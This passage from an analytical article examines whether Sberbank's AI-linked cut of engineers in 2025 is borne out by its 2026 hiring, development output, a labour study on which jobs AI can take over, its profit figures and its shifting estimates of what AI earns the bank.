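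The losses he wanted to end came to about 117 billion roubles in the first nine months of 2026, when the group's non-core activities, meaning those outside its main financial business, brought in 419 billion and cost almost 536 billion. A year earlier the loss was about 112 billion. If the 2025 review removed a lot of waste, it didn't do so in these activities. That is only weak evidence against the review, which seems to have covered the head office and its project teams, whereas much of the non-core loss probably comes from businesses such as online retail. Part of the plan, for instance, was to sell all the bank's unneeded warehouses to online marketplaces by the end of the year.

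### Hiring for AI work

Sberbank hired 990 people for AI work in the first nine months of 2026, almost three times as many as in all of 2025, while reducing its total workforce. They included 279 machine-learning specialists, 616 data labellers, who tag text, images and other material so that models can learn from it, and 95 people for other AI roles. *Сбербанк в 3 раза увеличил найм на направления, связанные с ИИ* (CNews, 2026) reports these figures, which came from the bank.

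These 990 recruits probably did not replace the engineers who left. Labellers make up 62% of them, and their work has little in common with building a payments system. The 279 machine-learning specialists are closer to engineers, but they equal only 3% to 6% of the 5,000 to 9,600 engineers the bank may have cut. And if the bank closed the dismissed engineers' projects, as Gref said, the recruits could not have taken over their old jobs.

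The figures don't show rehiring either. The bank didn't say how many of the 990 had worked there before. The count also leaves out ordinary software developers, so it would miss any the bank had rehired, perhaps as contractors. There seem to be no news reports of such rehiring, but Sberbank does not appear to have published the total number of engineers it hired in 2026, which would settle the question.

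### Software development with fewer engineers

Gref gave his best evidence that the bank could manage without the engineers on 28 October 2026, in his statement on the nine-month results. He said that generative AI had become an integral part of the work of practically every Sber engineer over the past year, and that the "volume of development" in September 2026 was 70% higher than in September 2025. *Результаты работы Группы Сбер по МСФО за 9 месяцев 2026 года* (2026), on the regional news site В городе N, carries the full statement.

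If that volume is a total for the whole bank, output per engineer may have risen by more than 70%, depending on when the engineers left. If the entire 20% cut came after September 2025 and the bank hired no replacements, four-fifths of the engineers would be producing 1.7 times as much, or about 2.1 times as much each (1.7 ÷ 0.8). If the entire cut came before then, the rise per engineer would be 70%.

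Gref did not say what he meant by "volume". It could be finished features, changes to the code or lines of code. If an AI tool writes 1,700 lines for a feature that used to take an engineer 1,000, the number of lines rises by 70% but customers get nothing extra. Comparing with September 2025 may also exaggerate the increase, because the review was probably under way then and engineers who expected to lose their jobs may have got less done.

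If the whole increase is real, it would mean that the remaining engineers could take on more work with AI's help, and that the bank might otherwise have had to hire again. It wouldn't show that AI took over the dismissed engineers' tasks, because nobody has to maintain a service that the bank has closed. The bank also made the cut before it had most of the evidence it now offers for AI's effect on its engineers. Earlier tools could write code, but it was in July 2026, in a statement on the half-year results, that Gref presented GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as a model that can write and run code on its own, according to В городе N's *Сокращенные результаты ПАО Сбербанк по РПБУ за 6 месяцев 2026 года* (2026).

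There is very little independent evidence on whether the bank's services got worse. The Moscow Times reported an outage in 2026 in which customers had trouble making payments and transfers. It also hit other major Russian lenders, so a shared cause is much more likely than a shortage of engineers at Sberbank. A fair test would compare the number and length of the bank's own failures before and after the cut, especially in systems whose maintainers had left.

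### What the labour study adds

In November 2026 Sberbank and the All-Russian Research Institute of Labor published *What Work Will AI Take Over?*, a study of which jobs AI could do. The researchers used descriptions of 19 million vacancies to list 45,500 typical tasks in 436 occupations, then sorted the tasks into three groups: those that follow set rules, which AI can automate; those that require decisions, which AI can help people with; and physical tasks, which stay as they are. In a shop, for example, AI could run the till, count the stock and help the shop assistant advise customers, but filling the shelves would stay the same.

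According to Meduza, the study places engineers among the 38% of workers who will have to reorganise their work around AI, not the 13% whose work AI could take over entirely. In August, researchers at the Higher School of Economics had found that almost a third of Russian jobs were exposed to AI, but they considered the threat of full automation negligible.

The Sberbank study's result counts against the claim that AI had already replaced a fifth of the bank's engineers, but it depends heavily on the method. The study classes any task that requires a decision as one AI can only assist with, so a job full of decisions could not be in the 13%, however good the models became. The study also covers the whole economy, so its "engineers" include people who design bridges and run power stations.

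An employer may also need fewer people in a job that AI can't fully automate. If AI helps each engineer do 25% more, four engineers can do the work of five, and a bank with no extra work for them could cut 20% of its engineers. The study estimates that AI could free 27% of Russia's total wage bill, or about 25 trillion roubles a year, far more than one would expect if only the 13% were affected. So the study suggests that complete replacement is unlikely, but its findings are consistent with a smaller team using better tools.

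### Profits in 2025 and 2026

Sberbank's profit rose after the cut. It reached a record 1.7 trillion roubles in 2025, 7.9% more than in 2024, and Gref called AI "a key driver of our growth", The Moscow Times reported. In the first half of 2026 profit was 1.019 trillion roubles, up from 859 billion a year earlier, according to Ведомости's *Чистая прибыль «Сбера» по МСФО превысила 1 трлн рублей в первом полугодии* (2026).

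Most of the improvement came from lending. Коммерсантъ's *Чистая прибыль Сбербанка по РСБУ выросла на 18,2% за девять месяцев* (2026) gives results for the bank without its subsidiaries. Net interest income, which is what the bank earns on loans and other assets minus what it pays on deposits and other borrowing, rose by 24.1% in the first nine months of 2026. This increase of about 537 billion roubles was more than twice the 231 billion rise in profit. Operating expenses rose by 14.6%, or about 117 billion, so the bank spent more in total despite any savings on engineers. Without the cut, expenses might have risen further.

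By a rough estimate, the dismissed engineers had cost the bank 30 to 58 billion roubles a year, so the cut would have saved about 23 to 43 billion in nine months. That is 10% to 19% of the increase in profit, before tax. The true share is probably smaller, because the period used for comparison already included savings from engineers who left early in 2025.

Other changes were of similar size. In the first half of 2026 the group set aside 11.2% less for bad loans, according to ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк снизил расходы на резервы по МСФО в I полугодии на 11,2%* (2026). This alone added about 38 billion roubles to profit before tax. Gref also said in В городе N's *Результаты работы Группы Сбер по МСФО за 6 месяцев 2026 года* (2026) that lower interest rates were increasing demand for loans. At VTB, which had planned its own staff cuts in late 2025, profit fell by 19.8% in the same half-year, according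 to Ведомости. VTB's cuts were smaller relative to its staff and its problems were different, but the contrast shows that one can learn little about job cuts from a bank's profit.

### The bank's estimates of what AI earns

Sberbank has also put figures on the financial effect of AI itself, though they are hard to reconcile.

| When | Period covered | Claimed effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2024 and 2025 | 1.4 trillion roubles |
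| December 2025 | 2025 | 450 billion |
| December 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 550 billion |
| November 2026 | The last three years | About 1.5 trillion |

The November 2025 figure of 1.4 trillion rubles comes from Gref's remarks to journalists, which Interfax reported. If that figure and the 450 billion for 2025 were both right, AI would have earned 950 billion in 2024, more than twice as much as in 2025. It seems more likely that the 1.4 trillion was a total for 2024 to 2026. That would leave 400 billion for 2024 and be close to the 1.5 trillion for three years that Gref claimed at the November 2026 Investor Day (Сухоруков, 2026, *1,5 трлн рублей от ИИ, инвестиции в продление жизни, продажа активов*).

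Gref said in December 2025 that the effect of AI for 2026 would include revenue from personalised offers, better pricing, lower credit losses and cost savings, according to Interfax. Only the cost savings could include the engineers' pay, which at 30 to 58 billion roubles a year would be 5% to 11% of the 550 billion. The rest depends on guessing what the bank would have earned without AI. For instance, an AI assistant writes loan offers for corporate clients, and 96% of corporate borrowers had received one. If a factory accepts one, the bank can count the income as an effect of AI, although the factory might have borrowed the same sum through a human loan officer.

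To calculate how much the cut saved, Sberbank would have to add up what the closed projects and their staff had cost, then subtract severance pay, any income the projects would have brought in and the cost of work that other teams had to take on. It would also have to exclude savings from projects it would have closed without the AI review. It does not appear to have published any of these amounts.
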